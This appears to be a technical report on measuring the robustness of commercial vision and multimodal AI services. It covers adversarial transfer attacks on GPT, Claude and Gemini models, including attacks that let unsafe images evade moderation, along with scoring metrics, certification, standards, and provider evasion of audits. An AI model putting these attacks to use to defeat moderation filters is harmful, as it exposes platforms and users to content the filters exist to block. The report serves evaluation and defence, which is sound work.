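JPEG compression had little effect on these attacks, although it can weaken the perturbations from a query search. Jia and colleagues applied several clean-up methods to 100 altered images before sending them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered the average attack success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and the best method, a trained image cleaner called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.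 A provider could use such filters, but they stop only some attacks and could also blur fine detail in ordinary photographs.

Jia and colleagues, like Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, used images of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photograph, so their results don't show how well the perturbations would survive if a service had to shrink a large upload.

Nie and colleagues also tried the attack on image moderation, using unsafe pictures from UnsafeBench. They asked two general models whether each picture belonged to a given unsafe category. Averaged over four categories, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and 9.1% of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% and 1.0%.

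After the alteration, GPT-5.5 must have missed at least 88% of the pictures it had originally detected. These models were answering a moderation question, whereas Alecci and colleagues tested dedicated services, so the rates don't apply to those services.

### Rival attacks and who runs them

Each of these studies introduces a new attack and reports that it has the best average. The researchers rerun rival methods themselves and have little incentive to get the best results from them. This can favor the new attack even without bad faith, because people who have spent months adjusting their own method usually know it much better than a rival's code.

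Reruns of M-Attack and FOA-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced very different success rates. Nie and colleagues report 42.8% for M-Attack and 50.2% for FOA-Attack, and Jia and colleagues report 42.5% and 47.4%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only 9% and 20%, although their lower threshold should have made success easier. Their sample of 100 images is too small for precise estimates, but chance alone can't explain a gap that large. They also used a different set of surrogate models. The largest advantage they claim is on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it needs independent confirmation.

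Their comparison is much closer on GPT-5, where the better attack depends on the measure. M-Attack succeeded for 96 of 100 images, and their own attack, which used 121 queries per image, succeeded for 97. On the keyword measure, M-Attack matched at least two keywords for 63% of images, compared with 39% for their attack.

Teams also differ in how they set up the attacks they compare with their own. Jia and colleagues gave nearly all of them the same surrogates as their attack, which removes one advantage but may not suit every method. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the settings from each attack's original paper. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different success rates for the same attack. The teams are not entirely independent, since Xiaojun Jia is an author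 of both papers and of the one that introduced FOA-Attack.

The choice of images can affect results as much as the choice of attack. On the same six commercial models, the attack of Jia and colleagues averaged 75.0% on 1,000 image pairs and 85.5% on the 100 pairs used in their smaller experiments. The two strongest rival attacks also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so those pairs were apparently easier, and the gap wasn't simply a result of tuning the new attack to them. Testing more models doesn't correct for this, because every model gets the same easy images.

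For the same reason, the 77.1% and 66.7% averages don't show that Nie's attack is better than Jia's. The targets differ, and on the models that both teams tested, Nie's team usually got higher rates for the rival attacks too. For a fair comparison, someone with no attack of their own would need to run both on the same images with the same judge.

### Whether newer models are harder to fool

If providers were making their models more robust, the same attack should succeed less often on each new version. The best evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who tested older and newer models on the same 1,000 image pairs. The table includes MPCAttack, a competing attack from 2026, because a pattern that appears with two attacks is less likely to be specific to one.

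| Model | Jia and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Newer versions were sometimes harder to fool and sometimes easier. GPT-5.5 was slightly easier to fool than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to fool than both. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier than 3.5 Flash.

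Part of the improvement in GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 might be an artefact of tuning. Jia and colleagues chose their attack's settings by testing it on the older models, which could give it an advantage against those models. But MPCAttack also did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so tuning probably isn't the whole explanation.

Comparisons with still older models are less reliable. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. On GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues got 29.1% with the same attack and Jia and colleagues got 21.9%. These lower rates may not reflect a large improvement in OpenAI's models, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a newer model easier to fool than an older one. Using the lower threshold for both, they got 96% with M-Attack on GPT-5 and 67% on the older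 o3.

Longer reasoning seems to have little effect on whether these attacks succeed. When Nie and colleagues set GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort, their attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy turned on extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6, their attack's rate fell from 64% to 60%. If a model misreads an image from the start, more reasoning can't easily correct the mistake, and in one example from Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 described the attack's target scene only when it reasoned for longer.

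The evidence suggests that some new models resist particular attacks better than their predecessors did, but none of the models in the table was close to safe from the newest attack. Each rate applies only to the model version available on the day of the test.

### Reading a low transfer rate

As with query searches, a low success rate may mean that the attack was weak. Nie and colleagues tested four attacks on GPT-5.4 and measured success rates of 1.8% for COA, 2.3% for AnyAttack, 29.1% for M-Attack and 77.2% for their own. COA and AnyAttack both date from 2025, so even a fairly recent attack can be a weak test.

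The choice of surrogates can mislead in the same way. If the surrogates resemble one provider's model more than another's, the first provider will get a worse result even if both models are equally fragile. The ten models in Nie's main test ranged from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok. Some of that spread may reflect how closely each model resembles the three surrogates, and a different set of surrogates could change the ranking.

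An image that fails to transfer may still be a useful starting point for an attacker's query search, as in DP-TRAE. A test that uploads each image only once does not cover this second stage.

A targeted test also misses many errors. If the model describes neither the butterfly nor the sleeper, the attack fails under the judge's rule, but the customer still gets a wrong answer. Nie and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. In a separate test, they asked six models questions about the source images and compared the answers with known ones, which requires no similarity threshold.

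On GPT-5.4, M-Attack steered 29.1% of the images in the main test to their targets. In the question test, it cut the share of exactly correct answers from 55.1% to 25.5%, so more than half of the answers that GPT-5.4 had originally got right were wrong after the attack. The two tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a provider that looked only at the 29.1% would badly underestimate how often its customers could get wrong answers.

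## How robustness is scored

M-Attack's two results on GPT-5.4 can both be accurate because they count different failures and divide by different totals. Anyone comparing services needs to know which failures a score includes and which images it excludes.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the service still answers correctly after the attack has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of eligible images for which the altered version produces the error sought. Usually an image is eligible if the service handled the unaltered version correctly. If any wrong answer counts as a success, and images that the service got wrong at the start stay wrong, then

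accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Accuracy under attack is more useful to customers, who suffer from every wrong answer, whatever its cause. The attack success rate isolates the effect of the attack, which helps engineers compare defences.

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 unsafe images to two moderation services, then attacks the ones that each service flagged.

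| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Lost under attack | 90 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 5% |
| Still flagged, out of 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 570 (57%) |

Service B lets 430 unsafe images through, compared with 190 for service A, yet B looks more robust because its attack success rate is half of A's. That rate excludes images a service missed before the attack, and B had already missed 400.

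Alecci and colleagues' results show the same reversal. After the colour channels were swapped, 3.12% of the images Amazon had flagged evaded detection, compared with only 1.32% of those OpenAI had flagged. Amazon had flagged more of the 1,000 images to begin with, so it still flagged 932 after the swap, against 900 for OpenAI.

The success rates for A and B are also measured on different images. B may have flagged only the 600 most obvious ones, which are probably the hardest to disguise. Suppose A flagged all of those too, and 72 of its 90 losses were among the other 300. On the 600 shared images, A would have lost 18 (3%) and B 30 (5%), so A would be more robust. A tester comparing providers should also report the success rate on the images that all of them flagged.

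### Margins of error

A test uses a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For a failure rate p measured on n images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives 10% ± 2.0 points for A's success rate on 900 images and 5% ± 1.7 points for B's on 600. The ranges, 8.0–12.0% and 3.3–6.7%, don't overlap, so B's lower rate is unlikely to be chance. The shares still flagged, 81% and 57%, have margins of 2.4 and 3.1 points, so A's better protection is also unlikely to be chance. The contradiction arises because the success rate and the share still flagged measure different things, so testing more images wouldn't resolve it.

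With a tenth as many images, the margins for the success rates would grow to 6.2 and 5.5 points, too wide to separate the services. B's range would also include impossible negative rates, because the formula works badly with so few failures (B would have three). An exact binomial interval is better. If a service has no failures in n images, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 images without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

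These intervals account only for the choice of images. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested whether automatic image-quality scores predict how well three classifiers handle ImageNet-C, which has 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Estimates for individual images had margins of only 0.001 because they used millions of predictions. When the unit of analysis was the combination, the correlations between average quality and average accuracy had margins between about 0.13 and 0.30. Similarly, a test with 10,000 images and five kinds of noise gives precise results for those five kinds but little evidence about a sixth.

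The quality scores were poor at predicting which images would be misclassified, achieving between 0.48 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tester therefore can't save money by computing such a score for the damaged images instead of sending them to the service.

### Scoring a set of attacks or corruptions

Testers often run a suite of several attacks on each image. Under the strictest scoring rule, a service counts as robust on an image only if it withstands every attack in the suite. Suppose two attacks each get 90 of A's 900 flagged images past the filter. If they are the same 90 images, the suite's success rate is 10%, but if the two groups don't overlap, it is 20%. Averaging the two attacks' success rates gives 10% in both cases.

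The strict rule suits deliberate attacks because an attacker can try one method after another and needs only one to work. It also exposes defences that protect against only one kind of change. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a defence against small changes to every pixel made a model more vulnerable than an undefended one to large changes to a few pixels.

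If one successful attack counts as a failure, the robustness score gets worse as the tester adds attacks. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Scores for two providers are comparable only if the tester used the same attacks and the same number of attempts on both. The tester should also resend the unaltered images just as often, or a service that gives varying answers to the same image will appear to fail under attack.

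For accidental damage an average makes more sense, because nobody chooses the weather to defeat the model. The mean corruption error that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C is such an average. For each corruption c, it compares the model's error rates at the five severity levels with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

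The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, where CE(c) is the model's average error on corruption c divided by AlexNet's. If a model's average error in fog is 40% and AlexNet's is 80%, the model's score for fog is 50%. Lower is better, and a model that scores above 100% does worse than AlexNet. Without the division, corruptions that are hard for every model would dominate the average.

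A second version, the relative mean corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean images first, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. Like the attack success rate, it can make a model look more robust than it is if the model does badly on clean images and so has less accuracy to lose.

Neither version is easy to apply to a cloud service. The tester has to map the service's labels and AlexNet's 1,000 classes onto a shared set, or leave AlexNet out and average the raw error rates. Either way, the result cannot be compared with published ImageNet-C scores.

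### The smallest change that works

All these scores depend on how much damage the tester allows. The median smallest perturbation doesn't require the tester to set a limit. For each image, a search records the smallest change it found that altered the model's answer, and the score is the middle value across the images.

Suppose an attack first succeeds on four of five images at sizes of 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps out of 255, and fails on the fifth at every size up to 16. The median is 5, because the fifth image ranks last whatever its exact value. The mean can't be calculated without that value. Hosseini and colleagues could report a mean noise density because the attack eventually succeeded on every photograph in their test.

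The median doesn't show how many images are very fragile. Wang and colleagues describe two measures that do. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is within a limit δ, and adversarial severity is the average size of those perturbations. With δ = 8, the five images give a frequency of 60% and a severity of 3.3. The name "severity" is confusing because a lower value means a less robust model.

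Severity can also mislead. If the provider improves its model so that the third image withstands changes of up to 12 steps, the frequency correctly falls to 40%. But the severity also falls, from 3.3 to 2.5, because only the two weakest images remain in the average. This wrongly suggests that the model has become less robust. Wang and colleagues treat frequency as more important and use severity to distinguish between models with similar frequencies.

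### Success as a function of the query budget

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of an extension to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, recommends reporting the effect of an attack as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries. For queries, the tester plots the share of eligible images that the attack has broken after 10 queries, 100 queries and so on.

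Two attacks with similar success rates at one point on this curve can differ widely at another. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RayS and ADBA had nearly the same success rate with 1,000 queries per image, but with 100 queries ADBA's was about twice as high. The early part of the curve matters more for a social network that suspends an account after a few dozen rejected uploads, and the later part for an API that accepts unlimited paid calls.

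The curve also helps in judging defences. If a provider adds randomness to its replies and the attack now needs ten times as many queries, attackers pay more and run a greater risk of detection. But if the curve still eventually reaches 90%, the adversarial images still exist, and someone who finds them another way can use them.

### Upper and lower bounds

Each image has a true smallest perturbation that changes the service's answer. An attack that succeeds with a change of 6 steps shows that this value is at most 6, but an attack that fails with 6 steps doesn't show that the value is higher, because a better search might succeed with 3. The smallest perturbation a tester finds is therefore an upper bound on the service's robustness, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack.

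This problem has affected many defences, which appeared to work until researchers broke them with stronger attacks (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A certificate guarantees that no change below a given size alters the model's answer, so it gives a lower bound on robustness. Some methods produce exact certificates by analysing a model's internal calculations, but in 2019 they worked only on networks of moderate size, and an outside tester can't see those calculations.

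Randomised smoothing can produce a certificate from the model's answers alone. Instead of asking the model f about a picture once, the tester makes many copies, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and takes the most common answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g. If the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer is p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation smaller than

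R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary on one side of the picture. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ away. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the boundary also moves the noisy copies, but the correct answer keeps its majority until the picture has moved by 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of wrong answers lets a smaller perturbation overturn the vote, so the guarantee holds for any model.

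The certified radius measures the total length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), rather than the largest change to any one pixel value. A perturbation of length 0.32 could change a single value by 82 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by about a fifth of a step each. The transfer attack of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy changed pixel values by about 8 steps, which is a length of about 12, nearly 40 times the certified radius. The certificate also does not cover inverting the colours, which is a much larger change still for most photographs.

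### How many queries a certificate takes

The tester estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the 99.9% lower confidence limit for p is about 0.78, so the certified radius is 0.19 rather than the 0.32 it would be if p were known to be 0.9. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is almost 0.32.

Even if all n copies agree, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the accepted chance of error. The table applies this limit with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and a price of $1 per 1,000 calls. It leaves out the smaller first batch of copies used to pick the winning answer.

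| Noisy copies per image | Largest possible radius | Calls for 100 images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 10,000 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 100,000 | $100 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 10,000,000 | $10,000 |

Making 1,000 times as many calls multiplies the limit by only about 2.5. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which was practical because they ran the model themselves.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which g gives the correct answer with a radius of at least r. On 500 ImageNet photographs, a smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and an accuracy of 67% on clean images. With 500 images, the 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Stronger noise gives larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable to the model. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a classifier with only 44% accuracy on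 clean images.

Cohen and colleagues trained their model on noisy pictures so that it would recognise the noisy copies. A customer can't retrain a cloud service this way, but can run each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate model that removes noise, before uploading it. This method, denoised smoothing, dates from 2020. Its developers used it to certify image classification through the APIs of Microsoft Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, with only query access to the models.

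The certificates apply only to the wrapped service, which adds noise, cleans the copies, uploads them and counts the votes. If a customer uploads a single adversarial image directly to one of the four raw APIs, the service may well get it wrong, even if the wrapped version has a certificate for that image. A tester therefore can't use an attack on the raw service and a certificate for the wrapped one as upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either. If the provider replaces its model, p may change, and the tester has to measure it again.

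Customers who want this protection have to pay for the vote on every photograph, so at 100 copies per picture, a bill of $1 becomes $100. The vote can also be too close to give an answer. When Cohen and colleagues tested their procedure on ImageNet, it gave no answer for 12% of pictures using 100 copies of each, 4% using 1,000 and 1% using 10,000.

### IEEE 3129 and other standards

The standard closest to this kind of test is IEEE 3129-2023, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service*, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published on 2 June 2023 and lists as active. IEEE describes it as a set of test specifications and indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, with a framework for assessing a service under various settings.

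The 34-page standard is for people who provide, develop or use image recognition services, according to GlobalSpec's page of the same title (2023). Its stated purposes include helping third-party laboratories score individual implementations, so it treats outside testing as normal. It covers both families of changes, whereas many academic studies cover only one.

IEEE's public summary gives no pass mark or list of indicators. A customer therefore learns little from a provider's claim that its service "meets IEEE 3129" unless the provider also publishes the corruptions, attacks, budgets and scores behind it. There is also little public evidence of how laboratories use the standard. The OECD invites users to describe their experience with it on a catalogue page of the same title, but the page shows no use cases.

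The same working group has since produced IEEE 3168-2024, a similar standard for language services, and lists no active projects. It therefore has no revision of the image standard under way, although many customers now send images to general multimodal models, which answer in sentences. Another IEEE project, P3157, *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models*, concerns computer vision models. It is meant to cover how to choose tests, how to measure whether they are complete and when to stop. A stopping rule would help testers decide how many failed attacks are enough. IEEE approved the project in March 2022 and lists it as still in development.

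The two main international standards bodies publish ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks in general. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, covers statistical, formal and empirical methods, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Roughly, these methods involve measuring error rates, proving properties and trying things out. Wang and colleagues reproduce the report's table of statistical measures, which includes accuracy, recall (for example, the share of unsafe images that a filter catches) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags).

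The second part distinguishes local robustness, which concerns changes to a single input, from global robustness, which concerns all possible inputs. A local requirement might be that a model still recognises a particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) lists one item from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, a planned standard on evaluating computer vision systems, and classifies it under accuracy and performance rather than security and robustness. Of the 21 standards and drafts it reviews, eight are at least partly in the security and robustness category, and two of those, IEEE 3129 and P3157, are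 only in that category.

Stefanidou and colleagues conclude that differences in evaluation methods make published results inconsistent, and they call for standard metrics and auditing. They also warn that too much standardisation could hold back innovation. For robustness tests, a standard reporting format would probably achieve most of the benefit with little harm to innovation, because testers could still use new attacks. The format could require them to report the number of images, the number eligible, the attacks, the budgets and the failures.

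### Whether one score can rank providers

A tester can fairly rank one provider above another overall if the first does better on every measure that matters to the customer, by more than the margins of error. Otherwise the ranking depends on how the tester weights the measures, and different customers need different weights.

The choice between services A and B depends on the weights given to misses and false alarms. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and the people who upload the unsafe ones attack the filter as in the test. A misses 190 of them and B misses 430. If A wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pictures and B only 1%, A raises 4,950 false alarms and B raises 990. A therefore misses 240 fewer unsafe pictures than B but raises 3,960 more false alarms, or 16.5 for each miss avoided. A platform for children would probably choose A. An archive of medical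 photographs might prefer B, because each false alarm could delay a doctor and few people are trying to upload anything forbidden.

A robustness score depends as much on the set of images as on the weights. Wang and colleagues report an argument that no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary where the answer changes, and a tiny change to an image near that boundary is enough to cross it. A score therefore describes robustness only on a particular set of images. OpenAI's filter, for example, was much less robust to colour changes on UnsafeBench than on the pornography set, so a ranking based on one set might not hold for the other.

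A laboratory that publishes a single grade makes these choices for every customer. If it also publishes the number of images tested, flagged, lost and wrongly flagged for each type of content, customers can apply their own weights, as in the 100,000-picture example.

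## What a black-box test cannot see

Even a complete count of missed and wrongly flagged images describes only what the service returned to one laboratory, on the day of the test, with the settings it used. Other customers may get different results because they use other settings or because the provider has since replaced the model. The provider could also recognise the tester and handle its images more carefully than usual.

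### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a test of Rekognition's face matching, which compares a face with a collection of photographs and returns those that seem to show the same person. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photos into the service and searched them for every member of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). In the test, which cost $12.33, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

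The ACLU used Rekognition's default settings, which returned matches with a confidence of 80% or more. Amazon objected to that choice. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) wrote for the company that 80% suits general uses, but that police should require at least 99% and treat a match as one input among others. According to GeekWire, Amazon also ran its own version of the search at 99% against 850,000 faces and reported no false matches.

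The ACLU's result holds for a customer who accepts the default confidence threshold. About 5% of the 535 members of Congress got a false match, and anyone with an account could have built the same system. The result doesn't show how often police would get a false match at a 99% threshold. Snow gives no confidence scores for the 28 matches, so readers can't tell how many would have remained at a higher threshold.

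Nearly 40% of the members of Congress falsely matched to arrest photos were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, a share that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The cause is less clear, because the model and the mix of people in the arrest photos could both have affected the result.

Amazon's result, as the company reports it, shows that the threshold matters a great deal. But a service that never returned a match would also have no false matches, so to judge the 99% setting, a police force would need to know how many true matches it excludes.

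Amazon's argument also depends on police following its advice, which kept changing. *About-Face*, a timeline by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), starts with an Amazon blog post about a police client that used a confidence threshold of 85%. After the ACLU's test, a spokesperson advised at least 95%, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), and Wood advised 99%. POGO then cites a Gizmodo report that one police client had no minimum. Its officers saw the five closest matches however low the scores, and Amazon had helped design the arrangement.

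When a system returns five candidates for every search, a search for someone who is not in the collection returns five wrong faces. The 535 searches for members of Congress would have produced up to 2,675 false candidates, and the outcome would have depended on the officers who reviewed them. A test of the interface can't measure how well those officers do.

A tester can avoid much of this dispute by setting the threshold as low as the service allows and recording every score. The report can then give false matches and missed matches at thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99%, so each customer can look up the one they use.

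In early 2019, Amazon made a different complaint about an MIT study of how accurately Rekognition classifies people's gender. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* objects that the study tested facial analysis, which describes a face, but drew conclusions about facial recognition, which matches faces. An error rate for one function does not measure the accuracy of the other, but this objection does not affect the study's findings about gender classification.

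### Filters around the model

If Google filters noise out of images before analysing them, as Dooley and colleagues suspected, its customers benefit as much as they would from a better model. But the test result is still a poor guide to the model itself, which might fail badly on noise that the filter doesn't remove. Losses in encoding can also make a model look more robust than it is.

Other filters could block the test itself. *Blacklight* (2020) proposes one that detects the nearly identical pictures that a query search sends. It converts random samples of each upload into short codes and counts how many match codes from earlier uploads. A high count suggests a search in progress. *Blacklight* is a research proposal, not evidence that any cloud service uses such a filter.

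If a provider used a filter that returned an error for every upload that looked like part of a query search, the search would fail however fragile the model was, and the tester would report that the service was very robust. An adversarial image built on surrogate models could still work, because the provider would receive it only once. A service that resists every query search but fails on many images built this way may therefore have such a filter, though the searches may also just have been weak.

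The filter could also affect ordinary customers. A fixed security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames a day, and a provider would have to tell these apart from an attack.

### Services that change without notice

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is the best record of how commercial services change. It contains 1,761,417 answers, collected between 2020 and 2022 by sending the same images, recordings and texts to the same services in different years. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset checked, improving in some cases and declining in others.

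Image tagging changed a lot. Chen and colleagues scored each picture by intersection over union, the measure of overlap used for face rectangles, but counted labels instead of areas. If a picture shows a dog and a ball and the service returns "dog" and "grass", one of the three labels matches, so the score is one third. On MSCOCO, the score of a smaller provider, Everypixel, fell by more than 20% between October 2020 and February 2022, while Google's rose by 1%. A customer who chose Everypixel over Google for its accuracy in 2020 would have had the less accurate service by 2022.

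About 70% of Everypixel's answers on COCO changed after an update. Its average confidence rose while its accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues think the update probably removed labels with low confidence, some of which were correct. A stricter threshold could do that with no change to the model, so these results may not mean that the model got worse at recognising things. Someone testing the API from outside cannot tell whether the threshold or the model changed.

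The same service can improve for one customer and get worse for another. Google's tagging got 1% worse on one collection of photographs and 3.7% better on another. Microsoft's accuracy on COCO rose by 10%, but the gap between its accuracy on pictures of men and on pictures of women also widened.

Other services hardly changed. Google's accuracy at reading facial emotions on one dataset was 67.7% in all three years. Test results can therefore remain valid for different lengths of time, and only rerunning the test can show whether a result still holds.

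Changes in accuracy also understate how much a service has changed. On a set of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's service rose from 74.7% to 78.0% in a year, but 20.6% of its answers were different, because the update had introduced new errors while fixing old ones. On the same recordings, the average confidence of Microsoft's service rose by 31.7% while its accuracy fell slightly. A customer who sends low-confidence answers to a person for checking would have sent fewer, even though errors had become slightly more common.

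Disputes over test results are hard to settle once the provider has replaced the model. In its reply to the MIT study, Amazon also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, that it had released a significant update in November, and that it could not reproduce the results. Outsiders usually can't rerun a withdrawn model, so they can't tell whether the update or the test method explains the difference in results.

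### A monthly check on 1,000 images

A tester can check for such changes by resending a fixed set of images with known labels at intervals. Suppose a service gets 900 of 1,000 images right. A month later, it gets 38 of those 900 wrong and 12 of the other 100 right, so its accuracy has fallen from 90.0% to 87.4%.

If these were two separate samples of images, the drop of 2.6 points would have a margin of error of 2.8 points, and the tester couldn't rule out chance. But the images are the same, and 950 of them gave the same result both times. Only the other 50 carry any information about whether the service got better or worse. If it had done neither, each of the 50 would have been as likely to turn right as wrong. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b answers that turned wrong and c that turned right, the statistic is

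(b − c)² / (b + c) = (38 − 12)² / (38 + 12) = 676 / 50 = 13.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 13.5 or more in about one in 4,000, so the decline is almost certainly real. Chen and colleagues report that Google charged $15 per 10,000 images in 2022, and at that price each run would cost $1.50.

McNemar's test can miss changes that cancel out. If 25 answers turn wrong and 25 turn right, the statistic is zero even though 50 answers changed, so a tester should publish both counts. Sending the whole set twice on the first day also helps, because it shows how many answers vary when nothing has changed. Someone who checks ten services every month for a year runs 120 tests, and about six of them would exceed the 5% cut-off of 3.84 by chance even if no service had changed. A stricter cut-off avoids most of those false alarms.

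### Which model is answering

A drop in accuracy shows that something changed, but a customer may also want to know whether the provider is running the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this for language models, which is easier because some developers publish the weights. The tester runs the published model, collects samples of answers from it and from the commercial service, and checks whether both samples could have come from the same source.

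The check needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the two texts have the same character. They then compare similarity within the samples and between them:

distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If answers agree in 30% of positions within each sample but in only 20% between the samples, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 0.2.

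In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models from nine providers, at less than $1 per test and without anyone's cooperation. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. In one case, the difference was about as large as that between Llama and another company's model.

A difference does not prove cheating, because the provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text, or made a mistake in the settings. Customers still have reason to care, because only two of the nine providers had disclosed such changes. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses his role and says the company did not see the results before publication.

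*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that try to avoid detection by using a cheaper model for a random share of requests, or by recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the advertised model. Random substitution is hard to find with an accuracy test. If the advertised model has a 10% error rate and the provider sends a tenth of requests to a model with twice that rate, the overall error rate rises only to 11%, which is within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 images.

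*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would rarely give, since legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers a little. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends ordinary questions, each only once, which makes the test harder to recognise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a seller, because the result covers only the questions asked.

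*FBI* (2022) shows that a tester can identify a classifier from its answers to ordinary photographs, without any adversarial images. The tester needs a set of known models to compare against. This works when a provider hosts an open model, but Google and Amazon don't publish the models behind their vision services. Their customers can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

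### When the provider recognises the tester

A provider that knows who is testing could serve them a better model than everyone else gets. Most research on this concerns fairness audits, which check whether a system treats two groups alike. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a platform that switches to a more lenient moderation model during the audit and returns to the stricter, biased one afterwards.

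A provider can pass an audit by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit with 400 queries, half from each group, in which the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so two changed answers are enough to pass. Improving a robustness score takes more changes. To cut a failure rate from 10% to 5% on 400 images, a provider would have to correct 20 answers. But it could easily recognise many of the test images, because many testers take them from public collections like ImageNet.

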